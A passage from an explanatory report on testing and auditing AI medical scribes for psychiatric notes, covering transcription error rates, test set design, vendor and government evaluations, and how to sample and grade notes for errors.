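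The order matters because a psychiatrist who has already read "normal" in the draft may remember the patient differently. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychiatric Training* likewise recommends that trainees complete their own assessment before seeing any AI output. Neither recommendation is based on a trial with scribes. A fairly simple trial could have half the clinicians enter their observations before reading the draft and the other half read the draft first, with errors planted in both groups' drafts.

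### Drafts that leave less to check

Software makers could also reduce the number of claims that only the clinician can verify. Roth and Ayers propose several ways to do this, which they describe as their own clinical reasoning, not validated guidelines.

A provenance label shows whether the software transcribed a statement or inferred it, or whether the clinician entered it. In Maya's draft, the line about her sleep could link to the point in the recording where she said she had mostly stopped lying awake, but "Denies suicidal ideation" would have nothing to link to. The software might mislabel a statement, but a reviewer could test a link by playing a few seconds of audio. A link is also better evidence than the software's explanation. Some tools may already let clinicians question a draft in a chat, but Roth and Ayers point out that the reply is just more generated text.

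Labels would help an emergency doctor only if they stayed in the note after the psychiatrist signed it. If signing the note relabelled every inference as a clinician's observation, the doctor couldn't tell which statements the AI had inferred. It would be safer to change a label only when the psychiatrist confirms that particular statement. No scribe on the market seems to label every statement this way, and there don't seem to be any published trials. Menz and colleagues' prototype comes close, because it attached image frames and a transcript to each report, which reviewers could use to resolve all ten omissions.

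Leaving fields blank is simpler. If the software has no evidence about eye contact, it can prompt the clinician to fill in that field or omit it. Vail and colleagues' rating system skips slowed movement, agitation and anxious behaviour during the interview because a transcript can't support a score for them. The template in the Dubai study marked undiscussed topics as "not done", and one psychiatrist found it useful to learn that forensic history was missing. A similar mark in Maya's risk statement would have been accurate and would have reminded her psychiatrist to ask.

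Leaving a field blank can still lead to an unsupported observation in the signed note, because a clinician in a hurry may fill it with a stock phrase such as "good eye contact". Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens compared with clinicians accepting the software's guess.

Separate switches would let a hospital turn on the history while leaving observations and diagnosis to the clinician. They would also let the hospital measure errors in the history separately from errors in the plan. Accurx has made part of this choice for its customers. Tabner, who manages the company's mental health business, writes in *The challenges of ambient scribe technology in mental health* (2025) that it designed its scribe not to make judgments, clinical impressions or diagnoses, but gives no test results. This boundary may be hard to keep, because even summarizing what Maya said involves deciding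 which parts matter clinically.

With observations switched off, the clinician would have to fill in a few fields at every appointment. If this took 30 seconds, a psychiatrist with 14 appointments a day would spend seven minutes on it. The psychiatrist would save some of that time by no longer having to correct the software's guesses about how patients looked and moved.

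## Can a product be shown to be accurate on psychiatric speech before it is used?

Nobody seems to have published a test showing that an AI scribe is accurate on psychiatric speech. In the basic test, a vendor or hospital plays recordings to the product and compares the output with what people said. The largest such tests cover general medicine, and the psychiatric ones either are very small or check only the transcript, not the note.

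### Testing the transcript and the note

A good test measures transcription and note-writing separately, as Gülegen and colleagues did at the Charité. The transcripts had an error rate of about 9%, but the finished reports agreed with the audio on only 78% of the checklist items, compared with 94% for the interviewers' own reports.

The second stage can correct mistakes from the first, but it can also add new ones. In the Charité transcripts, a patient taking a blood pressure drug was recorded as having "hypothermia" instead of hypertension. The report on what appears to be the same patient correctly gave high blood pressure as the reason for the drug, presumably because the language model associated the drug with that condition. The interviewer also recorded that this patient had passive wishes to be dead but no suicidal thoughts or plans, but the scribe wrote "Suicidality is present".

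A vendor can find out whether errors come from the speech recognition or the note-writing model by running the model twice, once on a careful human transcript and once on the software's transcript. Errors that appear only in the second note probably come from the speech recognition. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) used this design for a different task, giving language models a human transcript and three machine transcripts of the same recordings. A hospital may not be able to run this test on a commercial scribe, which might accept only audio. It can still compare the finished note with the recording, which matters more to the patient than knowing which stage caused an error.

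### Counting wrong words

Vendors and researchers usually measure transcription by word error rate. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) gives the standard formula:

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a patient says, "Um, well, I have not, you know, had, um, like, thoughts of, uh, I mean, killing myself since, um, the last time I saw you." That is 25 words, ten of them filler. If the software drops all the filler, its ten deletions give a word error rate of 40%, but the transcript keeps the patient's meaning: "I have not had thoughts of killing myself since the last time I saw you." If the software keeps the filler and drops only "not", its word error rate is 4%, but the transcript records that the patient has had suicidal thoughts.

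The formula gives every word the same weight, so the dangerous transcript scores ten times better than the harmless one. Averaging over a whole appointment doesn't fix this, because a half-hour interview contains a few thousand words and losing one "not" changes the score by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) tested how well word error rate tracks clinical harm in *WER is Unaware*. They paired 298 patient statements, from calls after cataract surgery and mock general practice consultations, with faulty machine transcripts. Two clinicians judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate predicted their judgments poorly. Measures that compare the meaning of two sentences did somewhat better, but none was reliable.

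The clinicians agreed on only 79% of the labels before they discussed their differences, mostly because one saw a minor effect where the other saw none. A count of harmful errors is therefore less exact than a count of wrong words, but much closer to what a hospital needs to know. Hospitals will rarely find such a count in public rankings. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), a popular ranking of speech recognition systems reports only word error rate and speed.

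Word error rates from different studies are also hard to compare. Before scoring, Gülegen and colleagues deleted fillers such as "hmm" from both transcripts and spelled out slang and contractions. Another team could keep the fillers, count every missing "um" as an error and report a much higher rate for the same software.

### How well does software transcribe psychiatric speech?

Published error rates for transcribing psychotherapy have hardly changed since 2020. That year, Miner and colleagues' *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy* reported a word error rate of 25% overall and 34% in sentences that clinicians had identified as related to harm. *Development and validation of large language model rating scales* compared transcripts from a newer system, WhisperX, with human transcripts of 342 German therapy sessions and found an average word error rate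 of about 27%.

This doesn't mean that speech recognition has stopped improving. The German study averaged the error rates of individual sentences, so one wrong word in a two-word answer counted as much as fifty wrong words in a hundred-word sentence. The two studies also covered different languages. Most of the recent research uses versions of Whisper, which dates from 2022, and a commercial scribe may use something better.

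Error rates on other recordings were even higher. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* reports a rate of 34% on ten test sessions for a version of Whisper adapted to mental health sessions led by lay counsellors in Kenya. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) reports 45% for real primary care visits. The researchers think this figure overstates the errors, partly because the human transcripts contained placeholders for names and notes about background sounds, which were scored as missing words. Poor audio also raised the rate. The Charité's 9% came from recordings of staff and volunteers playing patients, made with a phone placed to pick up both speakers clearly.

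Psychosis makes transcription harder. *Automated speech-fluency explanations for schizophrenia diagnosis* tested three speech recognition systems, and all three were less accurate for people with schizophrenia than for healthy volunteers. The best system's word accuracy was 75% for the volunteers and 52% for the patients. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), WhisperX had an overall error rate of 14.5%, and errors became somewhat more common as speakers' thinking became more disorganised. An AI scribe may therefore be least accurate for the patients whose exact words matter most to the mental status examination.

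Tests with actors may miss errors that real patients' speech would cause, because someone playing a patient with delusions may still speak in clear, complete sentences. One of the six Charité interviews had a simulated patient with schizophrenia, and its error rate was 9%, almost exactly the average, though a single interview proves little.

There is less evidence on depression and distress. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, three sizes of Whisper had error rates of 9% to 10% on older adults speaking spontaneously. Nearly half of the errors were deletions, and the software tended to drop hesitations. These omissions rarely matter to the history, but a psychiatrist might mention halting speech in the mental status examination. There seem to be no published error rates for patients who are crying or whispering.

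Long silences may also lead transcription software to invent text. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested, more often when speakers paused for longer. *Reading Between the Lines* reports fewer such errors with WhisperX than with the original Whisper, so the problem has probably shrunk. But a low average may hide a higher rate among severely depressed patients who take ten seconds to answer.

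The evidence on accents is fairly reassuring, but it comes from general medicine. *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test* describes a trial with actors in four primary care scenarios, one of them about work stress. The scribe's errors were broadly stable across personalities and most accents, but some features of impaired speech caused clear problems. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for Canadian primary care and found that extra speakers and side conversations also caused problems in both transcripts and notes.

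Interpreters have received less attention. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* describes a February 2025 test of two scribes at a US veterans' simulation centre. Some scenarios included a translator, a relative or a noisy interruption. The clinicians came from cardiology, gastroenterology, cancer care and neurology, but none came from psychiatry.

### What would a psychiatric test set contain?

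A test set is a collection of recordings for which the testers already know what a correct note should say. For psychiatry, it would need both real and acted appointments. Real sessions, recorded with the patient's consent, contain speech that actors may not reproduce. Acted sessions let the testers include rare but very important statements without sharing a real patient's worst moments with a vendor.

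Ordinary appointments would make up most of the set, so that the testers could see how often the scribe makes mistakes when nothing unusual happens. The rest would be situations chosen because a scribe could easily get them wrong. These are invented examples:

| In the recording | A sound note | The likely error |
|---|---|---|
| A cheerful patient discusses holiday plans, and nobody mentions suicide | Leaves the subject out or marks it "not asked" | "Denies suicidal ideation" |
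| "I thought about it last year, but not now" | Past suicidal thoughts, none at present | Current suicidal thoughts, or no history of them |
| The clinician asks about self-harm, and the patient says nothing for 15 seconds and then changes the subject | The clinician asked and the patient did not answer | "Denies self-harm", or words the patient never said |
| "Oh yes, living with my brother is paradise", said bitterly | The patient is unhappy living with her brother, or a direct quotation | "Enjoys living with her brother" |
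| The patient says he doesn't drink, then admits 20 minutes later to a bottle of wine most nights | The later answer, preferably with the change | "Does not drink alcohol" |
| An interpreter says, "I hear my father's voice", then adds, "I think she means in dreams" | The first statement as the patient's and the second as the interpreter's | Both statements as the patient's |

The retraction about alcohol would be a particularly good test of software built like the Charité's. The denial and the admission would fall in different five-minute segments and reach the final stage in different summaries, so the model might not treat the admission as a correction of the denial.

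Some test situations should come in pairs that differ in one detail. In the Dubai study, "denied auditory hallucinations" followed a question about hearing voices, but Bokhari and colleagues point out that the same phrase could appear when nobody had asked. Testers could record an appointment once with the question and once without it. A product that writes the denial both times is probably filling in a standard phrase.

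The number of tests also matters. A scribe that makes a severe error on 10% of recordings about suicide risk would still have about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of handling 30 different recordings without one. So 30 tests without a severe error can rule out, with roughly 95% confidence, only error rates above about 10%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 such tests. Running the same ten recordings 30 times each isn't a substitute, although a few repeats would show whether the product writes a different note each time.

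Testers should also report results separately for different groups of patients, as the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) recommends in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*. One of the framework's triggers for action is a gap of more than 10 percentage points in word error rate between groups. Its examples are demographic, such as race, accent and age, but the same rule could apply to diagnosis. In the schizophrenia study, the best system's word accuracy differed by 23 points between patients and volunteers, well above the framework's threshold.

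CHAI has a weaker standard for harmful errors in notes. Before a product goes live, its drafts should have "materially" fewer than 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate or severe harm. That figure comes from an earlier test of five scribes, and CHAI says there is no validated threshold. Few psychiatrists would want to use a product that averages one such error per appointment, but it could arguably meet this standard.

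### What have mental health vendors published?

The largest published evaluation of a mental health scribe comes from the online therapy company Talkspace. In *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers*, McCrudden, Swirbul and colleagues followed the company's own tool for about a year, while therapists used it to write more than 286,000 notes. About 98% of therapists' ratings were a thumbs-up, and the submitted notes were on average 93% similar to the tool's drafts. The researchers, all Talkspace employees, conclude that such tools may be useful "without compromising note quality".

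Neither the ratings nor the similarity score measures accuracy. Rating a note was optional, and therapists submitted only about one rating for every nine notes. A therapist who overlooks a denial the patient never made has no reason to give the note a thumbs-down. The similarity score, like the editing studies, can't reveal errors that therapists miss. Talkspace also adjusted its instructions to the model until average similarity stayed above 90%, which could favor drafts that therapists readily accept as well as accurate ones.

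Five of the company's clinicians separately checked the tool against a rubric covering subjects such as diagnosis and high-risk patients, but the study reports no comparison of notes with recordings. Many of the notes came from typed conversations, which need no speech recognition. The tool was also not yet available for psychiatry or couples therapy.

Eleos sells AI scribes to mental health and addiction services. Its *Ambient AI Scribe for Behavioral Health* advertises 70% less administrative time and software that fills in 80% of a progress note, but neither number measures how much of that text is correct. A sponsored white paper from Eleos (2023) claimed that its technology was reliable across 34,000 real therapy sessions. The sample is large, but the technology is now several years old and the claim came from the company selling it.

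The Charité study also has a vendor connection, since Haaf works for the company that makes the scribe. But it compared the reports with the audio, and two psychiatrically trained raters scored every report without seeing each other's ratings. It also reported results unfavorable to the product. Although the study used only six simulated interviews, a buyer can learn more about accuracy from it than from Talkspace's 286,000 notes.

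Vendors can do better, as one has in general medicine. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* evaluated a scribe made by Suki on 97 recorded visits in five specialties, none of them psychiatry. For each visit, a specialist wrote a note from the recording, and two other experts scored both that note and the scribe's. A mental health vendor could copy the design, preferably with an outside group choosing the recordings and publishing the results even if they are unfavorable.

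### Ontario's test of 20 products

A purchaser can test scribes, find serious errors and still approve the products. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, did this when it set out to create a list of approved scribes for doctors and hospitals to choose from, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. The bidders produced notes from these without the evaluators watching, and signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

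All 20 products that Supply Ontario later approved had made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine included details that never came up in the recordings, such as a referral for therapy, a finding of "no masses" or a statement that the patient was anxious. Seventeen missed key details about the patients' mental health in at least one of the two conversations, and six did so in both.

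Two recordings are far too few to estimate how often any product makes a mistake. Because every product processed the same two, one unclear drug name could account for most of the 12 medication errors. The mental health result is harder to dismiss, since 17 products lost details that were in the recordings. If the patients had mainly come about something else, the products may have left out mental health details as background, and they might do better in a psychiatric appointment, where mental health is the main subject. The published account doesn't describe the conversations in enough detail to tell whether this was the case.

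The errors had little effect on which products won approval. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 available points, or about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum score for accuracy. The approved vendors averaged 405 points, including 12 for accuracy, so a vendor with average scores would still have passed with zero for accuracy.

The Auditor General of Ontario found other weaknesses in the process. Without a live demonstration, a vendor could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best note. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias, for example against patients with accents, but didn't ask for test results.

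Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, bias and security more weight, saying the existing balance was appropriate. It agreed to set minimum scores in future and to require bias test results, and said it would consider live demonstrations. It also agreed to explore requiring clinicians to confirm that they had reviewed each note.

Many physicians thought the audit was unfair. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped develop a scribe, told Glauser in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had improved much since then. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk said it was "not news" that scribes of that period hallucinated. He added that every serious rollout assumes a clinician will review the notes.

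Li is right that the 2024 results are a poor guide to current products. But this also weakens the approvals, since doctors were choosing from a list based on tests of software that vendors may have replaced. Falk's point about review is less reassuring without good evidence that clinicians catch most errors, and the evidence from AI-drafted messages suggests that they may not. Even satisfied users find mistakes that would matter in psychiatry. Nihal Haque, a Toronto geriatrician who considers his scribe highly accurate, told Glauser that it once recorded that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week did not drink.

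Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use scribes, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that Supply Ontario's reliance on what vendors said about themselves was a bigger failure than the hallucinations that attracted the headlines. They are mainly concerned with privacy and security, for which 11 of the 20 vendors had supplied no outside audit report. The same criticism applies to accuracy, since the evaluators had only the vendors' assurance that the notes were unedited first attempts.

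### Better tests by purchasers

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, carried out a much stronger test. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how researchers had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians produce notes from the same recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing which came from software. According to NEJM Clinician, each visit had three human notes and six raters.

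The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. The gap was largest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, as Federal Practitioner reported. For chest pain, the scores were 42.2 and 34.8, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). Two recordings had speakers with accents, one had background noise and one had people speaking through masks. The gaps were wider with noise and masks.

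The human notes are the main improvement on Ontario's test. A detail missing from all 11 AI notes may have been inaudible, but if the clinicians caught it from the same audio, the software is at fault. The raters also didn't know whether a clinician or an AI scribe wrote each note, so they couldn't mark the scribes down out of dislike for AI unless the writing style revealed which notes were AI-written.

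The study still gives a psychiatric service little help in choosing a product. None of the five visits was for mental health. The scoring form combined accuracy with qualities such as organisation and brevity, so a well-organised note with a false denial could outscore a messy but correct one. The researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting the results for particular vendors, so a hospital can't find out which of the 11 did best.

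A hospital can also run its own test without a research department. In *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, Frost, Collier and colleagues describe how McLeod Health, a group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, compared four AI scribes in 2024. Three physicians saw 15 simulated patients in a conference room over two days, following scripts that included difficult accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. Three vendors recorded the visits live and had to hand over the notes immediately, unedited. The fourth worked from recordings. A panel of 25 staff then ranked the products without knowing which was which.

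This closes the loophole in Ontario's process, at least for the three vendors present. But the panel ranked the notes by overall quality, which can identify the best of four products without showing whether any of them is safe. The scripts covered family medicine, cardiology and general surgery. The roughly 30 physicians who later chose between the two finalists came from nearly every major specialty except psychiatry and paediatrics.

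A mental health service could keep McLeod's format but change the scripts and the scoring. A psychiatrist could interview actors playing out situations like those in the table, then list what each note should contain before seeing the AI drafts. Reviewers would count severe errors against that list, and the service would decide beforehand how many would rule a product out. It would still need some recordings of real patients, as the Charité's simulated patient with schizophrenia suggests.

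### After an update or in a new clinic

A pass applies only to the version tested. A vendor may later replace the speech recognition, switch to a newer language model or change the template, and any of these could fix some errors and introduce others. A better model could write more fluent notes but more often infer things that nobody said. The purchaser should keep the test recordings and run them again after each significant update. Results should be compared for each situation separately, because the average could stay the same while the scribe gets better at handling sarcasm and worse at handling silences. The recordings should also be kept private so that the vendor can't tune the product to them.

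The result may not hold at another clinic either. A scribe that works well with adults in a quiet consulting room could perform poorly in a children's service where a parent and a teenager talk over each other, or on a ward where several patients have disorganised speech. CHAI advises organisations to set thresholds for their own settings and revisit them as their patients and use of the tool change. A new clinic wouldn't have to repeat the whole test, but it should add recordings that resemble its own appointments.

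A good result would justify starting to use the scribe with the kinds of patients in the test, and perhaps only for the sections of the note that it handled well. It wouldn't justify dropping the clinician's review. Suppose a product made no severe errors in the risk statement across 300 varied recordings, which would be far better than any published result. Its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. If the imagined clinic's 5,000 monthly notes each contained a risk statement, up to 50 of those statements could have severe errors.

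## How would an institution audit a sample of notes?

In an audit, reviewers compare a sample of real notes with recordings of the appointments and count the errors. An audit covers the clinic's own patients and clinicians and the version of the scribe in use that month, unlike a product test. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to carry out ongoing audits of clinical documentation, and to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

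The basic method comes from medical transcription. *Health Information Management* (2025), a model policy published by the transcription association AHDI, has reviewers check a random sample of each documentation specialist's work every month. Unlike a transcriptionist, who types what the doctor dictates, an AI scribe selects what goes in the note, so its auditors also have to judge what it should have included. Nobody seems to have published an audit of AI-drafted psychiatric notes from everyday practice. Apart from one German study, the measurements below come from general medicine.

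### Deciding what counts as an error

Reviewers need a list of error types. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro and colleagues (2025) used four: omissions, additions, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. They turned 11 real outpatient visits, none of them psychiatric, into scripts, which medical residents and researchers read aloud to two commercial scribes. The residents then searched the 44 draft notes for errors, and two reviewers independently classified each error. There were 127 errors in 31 of the notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

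Reviewers also need a rule for what counts as an error. Biro and colleagues counted an omission when the scribe left out "key information". At UC Davis, Taylor and colleagues asked physicians whether the draft left out anything they would have included in their own note. Given the same draft, a psychiatrist who writes long notes would probably report more omissions than one who writes short ones.

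A psychiatric service would have to settle some awkward cases in advance, such as a note that mentions a past overdose in the social history but not in the risk statement. Some reviewers would call this an omission, and others would say the note contains the fact. The choice of rule can matter a lot. Fox and colleagues had an AI model re-examine 40 possible omissions that their AI reviewers had rejected, and it attributed 10 of the rejections to the supposedly missing fact appearing elsewhere in the note. A psychiatric audit should probably count the missing overdose as an error, because a doctor in a hurry may read only the risk statement.

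Inferences are also hard to judge. If Maya says she has stopped seeing her friends, the scribe may write "socially withdrawn". In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), Fox and colleagues, who work for a vendor, assessed the same notes under two rules. The flagged rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when they accepted clinically reasonable inferences. They prefer this rule because clinicians readily accept paraphrase and inference. The rule seems sensible for "socially withdrawn", but it would be risky in a mental status examination.

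### How many notes to read

If a proportion p of notes contain a severe error, a randomly chosen note has a probability of 1 − p of not containing one. The probability that n notes are all free of severe errors is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one, the auditor needs to bring that probability down to 5%, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Reviewers may also miss errors in the notes they read, so the auditor multiplies p by the share of errors they catch. The table uses 60% as an example, close to the average for the radiologists who looked for missing words in reports.

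| Notes with a severe error | Notes needed if reviewers catch every error | Notes needed if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

In the clinic imagined earlier, 2% of the 5,000 monthly notes contain a severe error and an auditor reads 50. The chance that the month's sample contains no severe error is 36% (0.98^50). If the auditor catches only 60% of errors, the chance of finding none rises to 55%. The auditor would then report no severe errors in most months, although about 100 patients a month had a seriously wrong note.

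Under the "rule of three", if reviewers find no errors in n notes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This follows from the same equation, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 50 clean notes, the rate could be as high as 6%, or 300 notes a month at this clinic. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the upper limit becomes about 5/n.

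A small sample of notes reveals little about rare errors. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports an outpatient trial that compared 18 AI-drafted notes with clinicians' own notes. The AI notes scored slightly higher for overall quality, 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6, largely because they were more thorough and better organised. But if one AI note in 20 contained a severe error, a sample of 18 would contain no such errors about 40% of the time.

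Estimating an error rate takes more notes than finding a single error. At 50 notes a month, the clinic's auditor would read 600 in a year and could expect 12 to contain severe errors. That result would fit a true rate from about 1% to 3.5%. The clinic would know it had a problem but couldn't tell whether a software update in June had made it worse.

These calculations assume that errors occur independently, but they often don't, because one clinician may mumble or one template may always fill in a denial. Fifty notes from 25 clinicians are therefore more informative about the clinic than 50 notes from one.

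### Random notes or risky ones?

An auditor can find more errors by reading extra notes from appointments where errors are more likely or would matter most. In psychiatry, these might be first appointments, appointments with a relative or interpreter present, and any in which the patient talked about suicide. For example, if 500 of the clinic's 5,000 monthly notes are high-risk by this definition, the auditor might read 100 of them and 100 of the other 4,500.

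| Group | Notes a month | Notes read | Severe errors found | Error rate | Share of all notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 500 | 100 | 11 | 11% | 10% |
| Other | 4,500 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 90% |

The auditor has found 12 errors in 200 notes, where a purely random sample of 200 would have contained about four. But 12 in 200, or 6%, is not the clinic's error rate, because high-risk notes make up half the sample and only a tenth of the clinic's notes. To recover the overall rate, the auditor weights each group's rate by its share of all notes:

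Overall rate = (0.10 × 11%) + (0.90 × 1%) = 2%

Each high-risk note in the sample represents five notes, and each of the remaining notes represents 45. The 12 errors therefore represent (11 × 5) + (1 × 45) = 100 seriously wrong notes a month.

In this example, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 200 random notes. An auditor who instead read 180 high-risk notes and 20 others would find about 20 errors, but the estimate of the overall error rate would be roughly twice as uncertain. Each of the 20 other notes would represent 225 notes, so an error in one of them would add 4.5 percentage points to the estimate.

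Weighting only works if the auditor picks notes at random within each group and knows each group's size. Notes read because a patient complained may contain many errors, but the auditor can't calculate an error rate from them. Including ordinary notes also guards against wrong assumptions about where errors occur. For example, the scribe could add a false denial of suicidal thoughts to the note for a short medication review that looks low-risk because nobody mentioned suicide.

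An institution could also pick risky notes by looking for warning signs. UTHealth Houston's *Trust, But Verify!*, a guide to auditing AI-drafted notes, lists several, including identical wording across appointments, contradictions within a note and notes much longer than before. Checking for identical wording could be a good way to find stock denials. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* proposes using disagreement between speech recognition models to decide which transcripts people should check first. This could pick out appointments with poor audio, but it wouldn't help if the scribe added a denial to the note despite having a perfect transcript.

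### Comparing notes with recordings

The audit depends on someone keeping the recordings. *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice* (Olsen, Harbig and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a scribe that deleted audio immediately and deleted transcripts and drafts within 24 hours. Two outside doctors could judge whether the signed notes were clear and well structured, but without the recordings or transcripts they couldn't check the notes against what the patients had said. According to CHAI, some vendors delete audio immediately and others keep it for about 90 days, while transcripts may last seven days or indefinitely.

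A clinic would have to choose appointments for the audit before the recordings are deleted, and get the patients' permission to keep the recordings for longer. It would also need the vendor's cooperation. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, a letter from NHS England and the UK's medical device regulator, Thompson and Tallon say contracts should give organisations the right to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the AI model changes.

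*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* argues that vendors should make their products easier to audit by timestamping each turn in the conversation and labelling the speaker. If auditors can't establish from the recording or the clinician whether a statement is true, they should report it separately as unverified, because counting it as correct could overstate the scribe's accuracy.

Clinicians shouldn't know which appointments are in the audit until they have signed the notes, because they might check those notes more carefully than usual. The clinic should also keep the original drafts so it can compare them with the signed notes and the recordings, and measure how many of the scribe's errors its clinicians catch. If reviewers found a severe error in each of 20 drafts and 12 of those errors were still in the signed notes, the clinicians would have corrected 40%.

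Reviewers should not know who signed the note, which product drafted it, whether it came from the high-risk group, or what another reviewer decided. Olsen and colleagues removed identifying details and shuffled together notes from before and after the scribe was introduced.

It helps to include some notes that clinicians wrote without an AI scribe. Fox and colleagues had no such comparison in their own study, but they cite *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, in which reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes. Without the physicians' figure, a reader might attribute the whole 31% to using the scribe.

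### When physicians review their own notes

In the UC Davis pilot, 31 physicians rated their own AI-written drafts, so the pilot needed no recordings or outside reviewers. They rated 356 of the scribe's 7,545 drafts and reported omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3%. Entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds.

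These physicians had been in the room, but a physician who had forgotten a detail by the time of signing had probably also forgotten it when rating the draft. Self-ratings are therefore a poor way to find the errors that most need an independent check.

The sample was not random either. All the physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, and they rated only 57% of the 620 drafts that Taylor and colleagues had asked for (20 per physician). If physicians skipped the survey on their busiest days, the missing drafts may have contained more errors than the rated ones. The pilot is an easy way to learn what kinds of mistakes a new scribe makes, but the 18% could easily be an underestimate.

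Biro's residents found errors in 70% of their drafts, compared with about a third at UC Davis. The residents had just read the scripts aloud and were looking for mistakes, which may explain part of the gap. The products and definitions also differed.

### Grading severity and settling disagreements

At UC Davis, physicians graded each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm). Confusing an electrocardiogram with an echocardiogram scored 2, wrongly stating that a patient was on methadone scored 3, and adding an instruction to start aspirin scored 4. The physicians used their own judgment, and one gave only a 2 to the note that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. A psychiatrist might well have scored that error higher, because it could affect what someone prescribes next.

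AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025) says that the values auditors give to errors should be consistent with their definitions. A psychiatric service could do this by writing its own examples for each grade of error. If a note falsely records that a patient denied suicidal thoughts, the error should be graded as serious even if the patient came to no harm.

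Two people should review each note independently and resolve their differences by discussion or through a third reviewer. A second review can catch false alarms as well as missed errors. Suppose 1% of notes contain a severe error and a reviewer wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. In 1,000 notes, that reviewer would flag at most 10 notes with severe errors and about 20 sound ones.

The clinic should keep both reviewers' original verdicts, because they show how far to trust the final count. The percentage of notes on which reviewers agree can be misleading when errors are rare. Two reviewers who each flagged 5% of notes at random would still agree on 90.5%, mostly because they had both passed the same notes. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

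κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two main AI reviewers in Fox and colleagues' study agreed on 86.2% of the possible errors they examined. Both rejected most of them, so they would have agreed on about 75.4% by chance. Kappa was therefore (0.862 − 0.754) ÷ (1 − 0.754) = 0.44, which is only moderate agreement.

Human reviewers don't reliably do better. The German psychiatrists in Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues' study agreed slightly less than the usual minimum standard, even though they were comparing short written notes. Agreement between the two doctors in the Danish study was much lower, at 0.19 to 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One rated overall quality higher after the scribe was introduced (4.63 out of 5, up from 4.00), while the other rated it lower (4.44, down from 4.58). One was a GP and the other a hospital rheumatologist, so they may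 have wanted different things from a note.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* reports high agreement between reviewers in three of its five specialties, and a mix of high and moderate agreement in the other two, paediatrics and cardiology. The statistic it uses can be high just because both reviewers give most notes similar marks, so this finding may conflict less with the Danish result than it seems to.

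Reviewers in both studies gave general ratings of quality. Reviewers would probably agree more often on narrow questions, such as whether anyone asked about suicidal thoughts. A psychiatric service could test this with a few dozen notes before starting its audit.

### How much does strictness matter?

Fox and colleagues' August 2026 study is the best evidence on how much an error rate depends on the reviewers' instructions. The three scribes produced 565 notes from the 142 consultations. An AI model searched each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to check. Two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each one, and a third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one. Some findings described the same mistake, so the researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors.

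They then had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, again with a different instruction. The strict instruction was to reject a possible error if the note was at all defensible. The lenient one was to accept any error, even a minor one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one accepted error |
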